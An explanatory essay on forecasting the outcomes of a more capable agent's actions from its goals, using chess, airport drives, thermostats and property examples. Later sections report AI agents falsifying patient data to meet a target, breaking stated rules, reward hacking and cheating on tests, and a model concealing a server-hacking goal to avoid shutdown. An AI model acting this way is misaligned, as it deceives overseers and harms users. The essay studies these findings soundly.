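# What one must already know to forecast the outcomes of a smarter agent's actions

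## How can one predict the result of actions one cannot predict?

An outcome-level forecast is a prediction of the kind of end state an agent's actions will produce, without a prediction of the actions themselves. Someone who bets on the world chess champion to beat a club player makes this kind of forecast, as does a passenger who expects a taxi to reach the station through unfamiliar streets. Each forecaster is less able at the task than the agent and cannot make an action-level forecast, which would specify the champion's next move or the driver's next turn.

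As machines overtake people at more tasks, people lose the ability to foresee each step the machines will take, so it matters whether they can still foresee the outcome. Writers on artificial intelligence usually answer that people can, and give the example of a chess champion, whose victory one can predict without predicting the moves. That prediction is more than a guess only if one already knows that the champion wants to win, is much the stronger player, and is playing a game in which greater skill can produce a win.

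### The grandmaster and the drive to the airport

*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with the puzzle of what it means to believe that someone plays chess well. In its example, the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player watching the game can guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move a weak player can find, so the guess is the same for both men in the same position. The belief that Kasparov is the stronger player therefore doesn't change which individual moves the spectator expects, and one might suspect that the belief is empty.

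Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player changes how the spectator expects the game to end. Every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, if resignation is counted as a move that leads to a lost position. The spectator puts most of the probability on a win for Kasparov, and the better they think he is, the more they put there. He could win in a vast number of final positions, and the spectator has no idea which of them will appear on the board, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still count against the forecast. The wins for Kasparov make up his target set, which is the set of all outcomes that would count as success by the agent's own goal.

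A sequel, Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008), considers a spectator who does not know which colour Kasparov is playing. Kasparov is as skilled as before, but the spectator can no longer predict whether White or Black will win. Knowing that a player is skilled helps one predict the outcome only if one also knows what the player is trying to achieve.

In the second example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will go at any one intersection, let alone the whole route, but is confident enough of arriving to rely on the ride for a flight that leaves soon. If the friend lived in another part of the city, the turns would be entirely different, but the visitor would be just as confident.

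Yudkowsky found this remarkable because most predictions either work forward from the present or use a formula that skips the intermediate steps. If a coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even. The same formula also gives the face after 37 minutes. A commenter under the post observed that astronomers can likewise find a planet's future position from a few parameters of its orbit, without working through the days in between. Those parameters also give the planet's position on any other date. The visitor's model of the drive, by contrast, predicts only the end of the journey, and it doesn't even require knowing the starting point.

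The prediction does require some knowledge of the friend. The visitor must know that the friend wants the visitor to make the flight, and must believe that the friend can plan well enough to get there. The friend must also know the city. Yudkowsky described this as a very abstract relation between the friend and the city, which the visitor can be right about without knowing any street names.

This little knowledge is enough because the driver chooses each turn to reach the destination and will choose differently if something gets in the way. A commenter on the sequel proposed testing where someone ends up after following a list of turns without being told where it leads. One closed street would ruin the journey, whereas a driver who knew the destination would go around it. In one respect, then, knowing only the destination is more useful to a passenger than knowing only the planned route,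 because the destination stays the same when the route changes.

### Vinge's principle

The claim that a forecaster cannot predict the steps a smarter agent will take is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would think of.

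*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website devoted largely to AI alignment, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A person who could predict exactly where a superhuman chess program would move in any position could play those moves and do at least as well as the program, which by assumption nobody can. Programmers who build a superhuman player therefore give up their ability to foresee its exact moves.

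In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned the same argument into a proof by contradiction. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he reasoned, but a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. The proof rules out only prediction that is both precise and consistent. A novice can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy allowed that a forecaster may do better than chance at guessing actions and may learn to predict overall outcomes.

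A reader of the Arbital article fairly objected that a patient person could work out every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, by following its instructions with pencil and paper. But the reader granted that this would take too long to be feasible, so the principle that one cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions still holds. It applies to forecasters who must predict with their own abilities in the time available, and the article adds that they work without machine aid. The principle does not hold in a game like tic-tac-toe, where a person can find perfect play and no machine can improve on it.

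A machine that improves itself faces this problem in practice. It must approve the design of a successor more capable than itself, and it cannot do so by checking the successor's future actions one at a time. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, introduced a technical paper on the problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call reasoning about a smarter successor Vingean reflection. The machine is in much the same position as a passenger who cannot predict a driver's route to the airport, except that it can inspect its successor's design beforehand.

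### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that a forecast of the outcome can be more than a summary of one's guesses about the uncertain steps leading to it.

Suppose a person plays chess against Deep Blue and, before each of the program's moves, assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves, the player could simply give each one 5 percent and be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 will be played. A somewhat better guesser would give more probability to moves that look sensible and less to moves that look like blunders.

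A hypothetical opponent, RandomBlue, replaces Deep Blue and does no chess calculation. In each position, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities the player would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The player's prediction of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents on every turn, yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

The second expectation is sound. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond what the player put into the probabilities, and it uses that knowledge poorly, because the player always chooses the best move they can see while RandomBlue chooses it only some of the time. Suppose that on each turn the player assigns a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look like blunders. Over 40 turns, the chance that RandomBlue makes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent, and most moves that look like blunders are blunders.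 If the player is well calibrated, Deep Blue will make such moves just as often, but it will pick the ones that only look like blunders.

By the rules of probability, the player ought not to be able to hold both expectations. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2, given move 1) × P(move 3, given moves 1 and 2) × …

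The opponent's probability of winning is the sum of these products of move probabilities over every possible game the opponent wins. Suppose the player uses the same strategy against Deep Blue and RandomBlue, and the move probabilities are the same for both opponents in every position. Then the products and their sums are equal, so the chance of winning must be the same against either opponent.

A logically omniscient reasoner, who sees at once everything that follows from their beliefs, would notice this and could not keep the two forecasts separate. A human player cannot sum over all the possible games because there are far too many, so the player can hold a belief about how the game will end that is not contained in the move probabilities. That belief can come from Deep Blue's record or from knowing that its programmers built it to search for winning lines. For RandomBlue, the sum would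 give the right answer if anyone could do it, because RandomBlue draws its moves from those probabilities. For Deep Blue, the player uses probabilities only because they don't know the result of a calculation. A reasoner who could complete that calculation would know the move and would not need the probabilities.

The same ignorance explains why a surprising move is bad news for the player in one game and good news in the other. Suppose the player expects Deep Blue to play x, but it plays z, which the player had given a 1 percent chance. Deep Blue plays whichever move its calculation rates highest, so it rated z above x and every other move, including several that the player thought decent. Most likely z is much stronger than the player realised, since even if x was worse than it looked, that would not explain why z beat the others. The player should now expect a worse result than before.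 When RandomBlue plays the same 1 percent move, it has randomly picked a move that the player had good reason to think poor, so the player can expect to win sooner.

A player who reads a strange move by Deep Blue as bad news assumes that Deep Blue is trying to win and judges positions better than the player does. If IBM's engineers had secretly altered the program to lose, the strange move might well be the blunder it appears to be. So the player uses knowledge of Deep Blue's goal during the game as well as before it, to work out what each new move is evidence for.

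In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, concludes from this that whether something calls for an outcome-level forecast depends partly on who is forecasting. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He cannot work out what she will do, so he can only ask what would serve her objectives. If Bob came to understand the world better than Alice does, he could calculate her steps and would no longer need to think about her this way. Outcome-level forecasts can still be useful to a forecaster who is able to calculate the steps, and they are nearly all that is available to one who is not. Demski, for example, understands well enough how ants find the food in a house, but it usually takes less thought to assume that they will find it.

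### From premises to a probability

Kasparov's spectator and the airport passenger reason in the same way, and the inference can be written out:

1. Goal: the agent aims at an outcome in a certain target set.
2. Capability: the agent is good enough at finding and carrying out suitable actions, in this domain and against whoever opposes it.
3. Domain: from the present situation some available course of action leads into the target set, and chance or outside events are unlikely to spoil it.
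4. Conclusion: the outcome will probably lie in the target set.

The inference can avoid the limit set by Vinge's principle because none of its premises mentions a particular action. Yudkowsky's remark that the friend must know the city falls partly under the second premise and partly under the third, since even a driver who knows the streets perfectly needs an open road to the airport. The third premise is easy to overlook in chess, where everyone knows the rules. It is harder to establish in a rich domain, which is too large and irregular for the forecaster to search for the best strategies or show that a goal is unreachable. The first premise can also be weakened. Some forecasters hope to do without knowing what an agent pursues for its own sake by relying on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means.

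The history of computer chess shows why the first premise is not enough without the second. Yampolskiy cites Deep Blue as a system whose developers could foresee that it would try to win, but not which decisions it would make. Deep Blue did win, but it is an example picked from among the successes. Chess 4.7 was also built to win, yet it lost a 1978 match to the chess master David Levy by 4.5 to 1.5, according to the chronology in *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides. Even when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the score was 3.5 to 2.5, which would hardly have justified near-certainty about any one game.

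Since a forecaster is seldom certain of any premise, it helps to put numbers on them. Either the agent aims at the target set or it does not, and the outcome may fall in the target set in both cases. The law of total probability then gives:

P(outcome in target set) = P(agent aims at it) × P(reaches it, given that it aims) + P(does not aim at it) × P(it happens anyway)

Suppose the airport passenger is 90 percent sure that the friend is heading for the airport. The friend might have misheard and set off for the railway station. If the friend is heading for the airport, the passenger puts the chance of arriving in time at 95 percent, allowing for the friend's competence and the state of the roads. If not, the passenger puts it at 5 percent, since the passenger might notice a road sign, for example. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86.

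We can use the sum to see where better information would help. If the friend had perfect skill and the roads were empty, the 0.95 would become 1, but the forecast would rise only to 0.905. Removing the doubt about the destination instead would raise it to 0.95. If the passenger had no idea whether the friend had heard "airport" or "station" and put the chance at one half, the forecast would fall to 0.5, however well the friend drives.

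The second term is large when the target set is so broad that most outcomes fall into it. If the passenger had predicted only that the car would still be somewhere in the city at noon, and thought this 90 percent likely whatever the friend had in mind, the forecast would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and knowing the goal would have added nothing. The term is small when the agent may want something incompatible with the target and has the skill to get it.

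When a forecaster is unsure what an agent wants, greater capability can make a predicted outcome less likely. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 40 percent chance that a chess player is trying to win and a 60 percent chance that the player has been bribed to lose. A middling player might win 70 percent of games when trying to win and 30 percent when trying to lose, since the opponent also makes mistakes. The forecast of a win is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. A far stronger player might win 99 percent of games when trying to win and 1 percent when trying to lose, which lowers the forecast to 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.40. As capability grows, the forecast approaches the probability that the agent has the goal in question. Knowing that the player is strong therefore helps the forecaster very little without knowing what the player wants.

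### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* quickly objected that there is nothing special about unpredictable steps leading to a predictable end. Nobody can predict a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine. One commenter asked whether this means gravity is highly intelligent.

RandomBlue suggests a way to answer this question. One can replace the process with a random one that draws each step from the forecaster's own probabilities, then check whether the forecast of the outcome still holds. If it does, the forecaster needed only the probabilities of the steps and the layout of the situation. If not, the forecaster was relying on something more.

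One can predict where a pinball will end up without predicting its path. One of the replies under the post simplified the machine to something like the Japanese game pachinko, in which the ball falls left or right at each junction in a network of tubes. Even if a coin toss decides the direction at every junction, the ball reaches the bottom because every tube leads down. The forecaster knows this from the shape of the machine, without assuming that the ball has a goal. If the hole is raised above the table or surrounded by a barrier, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. It will not climb higher ground to get to the hole, whereas a driver will take a detour away from the airport in order to reach it. The forecast changes again if a person works the flippers, because that person is trying to keep the ball in play.

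*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, treats a ball in a valley and far more elaborate systems in one framework. Each system tends towards a target region from a limited set of starting points, called its basin. A ball placed outside the valley will roll elsewhere or not at all. In this framework, the driver and the ball differ only by degree, in how much disturbance they can absorb. That may describe the systems correctly, but the forecasters still start from different knowledge. The ball's forecaster has looked at the slope of the valley, while the driver's forecaster relies on knowing what the driver wants, without ever having seen a map of the city.

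Coin tosses are a simpler case. Nobody can predict each toss of a fair coin, yet in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will lie between 469 and 531 about 95 percent of the time. This follows from the chance of heads on each toss and the independence of the tosses. The forecast requires no knowledge of a goal, and the lottery test changes nothing because the process is already a lottery. The prediction is also very broad, since about 95 percent of all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses fall in that range. A commenter made the same point about rising entropy, arguing that someone who is 99.9999 percent sure the outcome will lie in a class containing 99.9999 percent of all states knows nothing. Predicting that a car will reach the airport is much narrower, because the airport is a very small part of the places the car could reach by random turns in the same time.

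Thermostats provide a better objection. A commenter who knew control engineering wrote that with the dial at 20 °C, one can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. At best, one can predict that the heating will run more at night than by day, and less during a party. If the thermostat were replaced with a switch that turned the heating on at random with those rough probabilities, the temperature forecast would fail. The switch would not respond to an unexpectedly cold night, and the room would cool. The forecast of 20 °C relies on the dial's setting and the thermostat's tendency to correct departures from it.

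The thermostat's result can be predicted in the same way as Kasparov's and the driver's, so the commenter was right that the agent need not be very intelligent. Each premise has a counterpart: a set temperature, a heater powerful enough for the weather, and a room that holds its heat. If a window is open in January, the forecast fails even though the thermostat is working properly.

Vinge's principle, however, does not apply to the thermostat. The householder lacks the information about the weather and the guests needed to predict when it will switch. An engineer with a running record of the room's temperature could predict every switch from a simple rule, without treating the set temperature as anyone's aim. A chess spectator, by contrast, has all the information Kasparov has about the position and still cannot predict his move. The householder can also read the exact target on the dial,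 whereas forecasters of people and of advanced machines usually do not know the target so precisely.

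## How precisely must the agent's goal be known?

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal and is sure the agent will achieve it knows only that the outcome will be one of those that satisfy the goal. For example, a spectator who is certain Kasparov will win a chess game still can't tell whether either queen will survive or how many moves it will last.

How precisely the forecaster must know the goal depends on what they want to predict. A reporter who will print only the result needs to know that Kasparov wants to win. Someone who has bet on the game ending within thirty moves also needs to know whether Kasparov prefers a quick finish to a safe one.

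Some target sets are much coarser than others. *The ground of optimization* describes a growing tree that will still reach its full size if a gardener cuts off some of its branches, but probably in a different shape. Someone who knows only that the tree tends towards full size can predict roughly how tall it will be, but not where the branches will go. Flint also describes a team of builders working from a blueprint, who will put back any wall that a visitor removes at night. Their target set is much smaller, and anyone who has seen the blueprint can predict where the stairs will be.

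### What the goal leaves out

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that is not part of its goal. The agent can succeed with or without it, so the target set contains some outcomes with the side effect and some without. Even if success is certain, the forecaster still needs the probability of the side effect given success, and cannot work it out from the goal alone.

Another essay by Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which uses a small time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, sees a building on fire with their mother inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner sets it to favour futures in which her body is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body into the air. Anyone who knew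 the setting could have forecast that she would leave the building, but would have had no grounds for expecting her to survive.

Forbidding explosions doesn't help much. In Yudkowsky's story, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The owner can rule that out too, but only after thinking of it, and the pump can produce results the owner would never think of.

People seldom notice this problem when they make forecasts about each other, because they rely on a great deal of knowledge about what people care about that is too familiar to mention. The airport passenger expects to arrive uninjured and without the friend having run anyone over. The friend's wish to reach the airport in time implies neither, so the passenger has to draw on that further knowledge.

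Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless whatever grants it shares the whole of human morality. A forecaster can often manage with less. To predict whether the mother will be alive, the forecaster must know whether the agent gives weight to her life, but not how it feels about the family dog. Assurance that nothing terrible will happen requires something close to Yudkowsky's condition, because that forecast covers every feature of the outcome that anyone might care about.

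We cannot safely assume that an agent will leave alone whatever its goal does not concern. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may disrupt it severely for even a tiny advantage in its task. If a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot gains a little time by knocking the vase over and loses nothing it values.

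*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the problem into a small computer game based on Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The agent's reward depends only on reaching a goal square. A forecaster who knows only this reward can predict where the agent will finish, but not whether the box will still be movable.

If a designer also rewards the agent for keeping the world close to how it would have been had the agent done nothing, a forecaster has reason to expect small side effects. But as *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns, such an agent may avoid pursuing its task at all, or complete it and then undo the consequences, because the task's intended effects also change the world. The forecaster therefore has to know how the agent measures change, as well as that it is rewarded for avoiding it.

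### Suicide chess

Being wrong about the goal harms a forecast more than knowing it correctly but incompletely, the case considered so far. Suicide chess shows how much more. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but a player wins by losing all their pieces and must capture whenever they can.

In suicide chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. A spectator who mistakes it for ordinary chess, and who knows which player is stronger, expects that player to be the one with pieces left at the end. When the stronger player gives away a queen, the spectator may take this for a deep sacrifice, since strange moves by strong players usually turn out to be good. The stronger player then wins by giving away the remaining pieces.

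We can measure the damage with the Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's error. One takes the difference between the probability forecast and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose the stronger player wins either 70 or 99 percent of games, leaving draws aside, and the spectator knows this figure. The average scores are:

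| | Player wins 70% of games | Player wins 99% of games |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator knows the goal | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Spectator believes the opposite goal | 0.37 | 0.97 |

For the 99 percent player, the mistaken spectator gives a probability of 0.99 to something that fails to happen in 99 games out of 100, so the average squared error is 0.99 × 0.99² + 0.01 × 0.01², or about 0.97. Greater skill improves the forecast if the spectator has the right goal and worsens it if the spectator has the goal backwards. A spectator with the goal backwards would do better to ignore the player's skill and toss a coin.

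A very small difference in the agent can cause such a reversal. A programmer can make a strong chess engine rate every available position from the opponent's side and always play the move that leaves the opponent best off. One program of this design came last in a tournament of dozens of chess programs, below a program that chose its moves at random. Losing more reliably than random play requires knowledge of chess. Flint makes a similar point about a robot moving a vase to a certain place. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else just as skillfully, whereas no comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different valley.

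Most mistakes about goals are less extreme than a reversal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer's preferences as a reward function r\*, while the agent optimises a proxy r̂ that only approximates it. The agent's choice of policy determines the probability of each outcome. A designer who forecasts from r\* is using the wrong target set. The error does no harm where the outcomes that score highest on r̂ also score well on r\*, but it does harm in the case of the Outcome Pump. In most fires, people farther from the building are safer, but the greatest distances occur when the building explodes, and a more powerful pump would reach greater distances.

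### Three possible goals

A forecaster who cannot tell which of several goals an agent has may still predict a good deal. Suppose an experienced property developer buys a derelict mill. A neighbour who knows little about planning or finance thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she wants to convert it into flats, a 30 percent chance that she wants a hotel, and a 20 percent chance that she wants to knock it down and build a delivery depot. The neighbour thinks she has a 90 percent chance of achieving her goal, whichever it is. Suppose also that anything her goal doesn't require has a 5 percent chance of happening anyway.

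The forecast of any event is the average of its probabilities under the three goals, weighted by the neighbour's credence in each:

P(event) = 0.5 × P(event, if flats) + 0.3 × P(event, if hotel) + 0.2 × P(event, if depot)

Only the first goal requires that families move into the mill, so the forecast for that outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The flats and the hotel both require a repaired mill, so the forecast for repair is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. All three goals require the site to be back in use, so the forecast for that is 0.9. The table also shows forecasts for a more capable developer, who succeeds with probability 0.99 and leaves only a 1 percent chance of anything her goal doesn't require.

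| Event | Goals that require it | Forecast, capable developer | Forecast, more capable developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families live in the mill | Flats | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| The old mill is repaired | Flats, hotel | 0.73 | 0.794 |
| The site is back in use | All three | 0.90 | 0.99 |

As with the chess player who might have taken a bribe, greater skill only moves the forecast of an event towards the forecaster's credence that the agent has a goal requiring it. Her skill alone can't make the neighbour more than about 50 percent confident that families will move in. The neighbour could still be nearly certain that the site will be used again without learning more about her plans.

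Coarse knowledge of the goal is enough to forecast an event if the event must happen however the agent succeeds, whichever of the candidate goals it has. It is not enough for the target sets to have an outcome in common. A building with flats upstairs, a hotel below and a delivery depot in the yard would satisfy a developer who wanted any one of the three, but the neighbour has no reason to expect it, because a developer who wants flats can build them without the other two.

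When only some ways of achieving a goal produce the outcome in question, the forecast is intermediate. If the neighbour wants to know whether the site will have a restaurant, and thinks that two hotels in three have one, the hotel hypothesis contributes 0.3 × 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.18 to the forecast. The neighbour then has to forecast how the developer will choose to succeed, which requires knowing more about her than her main aim. Believers in instrumental convergence extend the same reasoning from three goals to nearly all goals.

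### Trade-offs, limits and good enough

Few agents outside games have a goal that divides all outcomes into success and failure. When an agent's aims compete, the forecaster must also know how much of one the agent will give up for another. Suppose a driver wants to save both time and money. One road takes 40 minutes and has a £6 toll, while another takes 55 minutes and is free. The driver will take the toll road if they value their time at more than £24 an hour, since it saves 15 minutes for £6. A forecaster who knows both aims but not this exchange rate can't predict which of the two roads the driver will choose. They can still rule out a third road that takes an hour and costs £8, because it is slower and more expensive than either.

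An agent may also refuse to use certain means, so the forecaster must know which limits it will keep to when they conflict with its main aim. Two tests of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, show that a forecaster can learn little about these limits from the aim alone.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on the same 40 scenarios. Each scenario had a performance target and ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible people, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory value of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that these values might be data entry errors and replaced all 25 with lower ones.

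Across the scenarios, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. A forecaster who knew only that the agent was trying to invite 50 patients could not tell whether it would honestly fall short or falsify success. The forecaster also could not safely judge a model by its predecessor, because when Li and colleagues compared models with earlier ones from the same product families, the violation rate had risen in four families and fallen in five.

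In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 office scenarios in which an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, for instance by sending a payment that still lacked one of two required signatures. When pressed to keep working until the task was done, the twelve models tested broke the rule in 8.5 percent of runs if the user had stated it, but in 43.6 percent if it appeared in an internal document. With the rule in a document, rates for individual models ranged from 1.0 to 89.7 percent. The highest rate was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which broke the same rules in only 15.5 percent of runs when the user stated them.

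The models had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3 percent of these violations, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89 percent of a sample that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Li and colleagues also found that models often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards. An agent's understanding of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule limits what it will do. An agent may also keep a rule without being guided by it. Lee and colleagues noted that one small model kept some rules only because it failed to carry out the task at all. These findings show that forecasters need to know how the particular agent behaves when its aims conflict with rules. They do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because both groups deliberately created such conflicts.

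Some agents satisfice, which means that they stop once an outcome is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The forecaster must know such an agent's threshold and how it chooses among the outcomes above it. The Outcome Pump shows why the method of choosing matters. Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her out. A pump that accepts any future in which she is outside, and resets all the others, doesn't change the ratio of these chances, so the firefighter is still 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the firefighter only if the pump favours the greater distance by more than 100,000 to one. A forecaster can therefore use what usually happens to predict an agent that accepts the first adequate result, but the same forecast may be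 badly wrong for an agent that looks for the most extreme one.

Even in chess, "trying to win" doesn't fully describe what a player wants, because a game can also be drawn. Suppose a player can steer the game in three ways:

| Style of play | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Balanced | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Sharp | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Under the usual scoring, a win is worth 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Balanced play then averages 0.30 + 0.325 = 0.625 points, against 0.515 for quiet play and 0.45 for sharp play. But in the last round of a tournament, a player may need a win to take first prize and see no difference between a draw and a loss. That player will play sharply, because sharp play gives the best chance of a win, at 40 percent. A player who needs only a draw will play quietly, because quiet play avoids a loss 98 percent of the time.

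With the same skill and the same opponent, the player has a 5 percent chance of losing when playing for points, 50 percent when only a win will do, and 2 percent when a draw is enough. A spectator who assumed the usual scoring would underestimate the chance of a loss by a factor of ten when the player must win. The spectator has to know which outcome the player likes best and how the player ranks the others.

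### Forecasting that someone else will lose

A forecaster may care less about whether the agent gets what it wants than about whether it will stop someone else from getting what they want. Forecasting the latter can require knowing much less about the agent. For example, chess and suicide chess each allow only one winner. A spectator who can't tell which of the two is being played, but knows that one player is much stronger at both, can still predict that the weaker player will probably not win.

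Outside games, no rule guarantees that one party's success is another's failure, so the forecaster has to establish that their goals conflict. Suppose the mill's neighbour wants the swifts nesting under its roof to stay. Flats and a hotel would both need a new roof, and a depot would need the whole building gone. The neighbour can predict that the nests will probably be destroyed without knowing which of the three the developer wants. All the neighbour needs to know about her goal is that it conflicts with keeping the nests.

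The developer's plan may be compatible with the swifts, since she could fit nest boxes under the new roof and still have her flats. To establish a conflict, the neighbour would have to show either that the developer can't succeed without displacing the swifts, or that every way of sparing them costs more than she is willing to pay. A cheap box might be enough to avoid the conflict if she cares about birds even slightly, but if she doesn't care at all, the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* implies that the smallest saving would be a reason to leave the boxes out. The neighbour could also offer to pay for the boxes, and would have to show that no such bargain was available before treating the loss of the swifts as settled.

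Two parties can therefore come into conflict even though neither wants anything the other has. *Be Considerate* (2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone standing between it and the counter. The robot doesn't want them dead, and they don't object to its getting coffee. To forecast what happens to them, one would have to know not only that the robot wants coffee, but also that they were in its way, that going around them or waiting would slow it down, and that it gave no weight to their lives.

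*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a more general reason to expect that some people will be worse off. People have arranged much of the world to suit their preferences, so changes that ignore those preferences are likely to be harmful on average. This supports a forecast that a powerful, indifferent agent will harm someone, but it gives weaker support to a forecast about any particular person. As *Be Considerate* points out, an effect that is good for one party may be bad for another. If the developer builds her depot, the neighbour loses the swifts, but a shopkeeper across the road may gain fifty customers.

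## How could a forecaster find out what the agent wants?

The mill's neighbour spread their forecast over three goals because they knew so little about the developer. They could narrow it by asking her what she intends, or by finding out what she did with the last buildings she bought. Someone forecasting a machine can also question it and look at its past behaviour, and may know what task its user set, how its makers designed it, or which earlier mind they copied. These are all evidence for the first premise of an outcome-level forecast, that the agent aims at a certain target set. How strong the evidence is depends on what else the forecaster has to know or assume.

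### Asking the agent and assigning the goal

An agent can convey a goal much more exactly in words than through conduct. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes a diner who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could attribute a desire this specific to someone who hadn't stated it. Dennett called a person's freely given word the best evidence of what they want, but he also noted that language can make a desire look more precise than it is. A customer asked how many baked beans they would like might give a number, even if almost any plateful would do. A forecaster who took that number literally would use too small a target set.

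The agent must also be sincere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers gave a language model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks. When someone asked the model about its goals, it reasoned privately that admitting its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers would get it shut down, and it answered that it wanted to help people. The researchers could read this reasoning, but a forecaster who saw only the answer would have started from the wrong goal.

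An assigned goal is the agent's goal only if the agent adopts it, so even someone who set the agent's task still has to find out what it wants. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents exploit a loophole to score well without really completing a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

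Suppose an agent asked to write a program gets it right 90 percent of the time if it works honestly, and leaves the work undone if it cheats. The probability that the user ends up with a working program is then 0.992 × 0.9, or about 0.89, at the lowest of these cheating rates, and 0.372 × 0.9, or about 0.33, at the highest. But a forecast that the program will pass its test could be correct at either rate. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task.

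*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports that the models it tested exploited bugs in METR's scoring code while showing that they knew users did not want this. The models also disavowed cheating when METR asked about it. A forecaster who relied on either the assigned task or the models' own statements would have wrongly predicted that they would not cheat.

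Gray Swan warned that small cheating rates add up, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8 percent of its chances, and the chances are independent, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 of them is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55 percent. The measured rate also varies with the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11 percent on CheatBench, a similar benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is more than twice Gray Swan's figure for the same model. The forecaster still has to judge how closely the task at hand resembles the ones in the test.

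### Design and descent

Deep Blue's programmers knew what it was aiming for because they had written the rule by which it chose its moves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "predictability through design competence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A forecaster who knows who will build an agent and what they will want from it can predict its goals even before it exists. But the forecaster must be right about what the designers want, and the designers must be competent enough to give the agent that goal and make it last.

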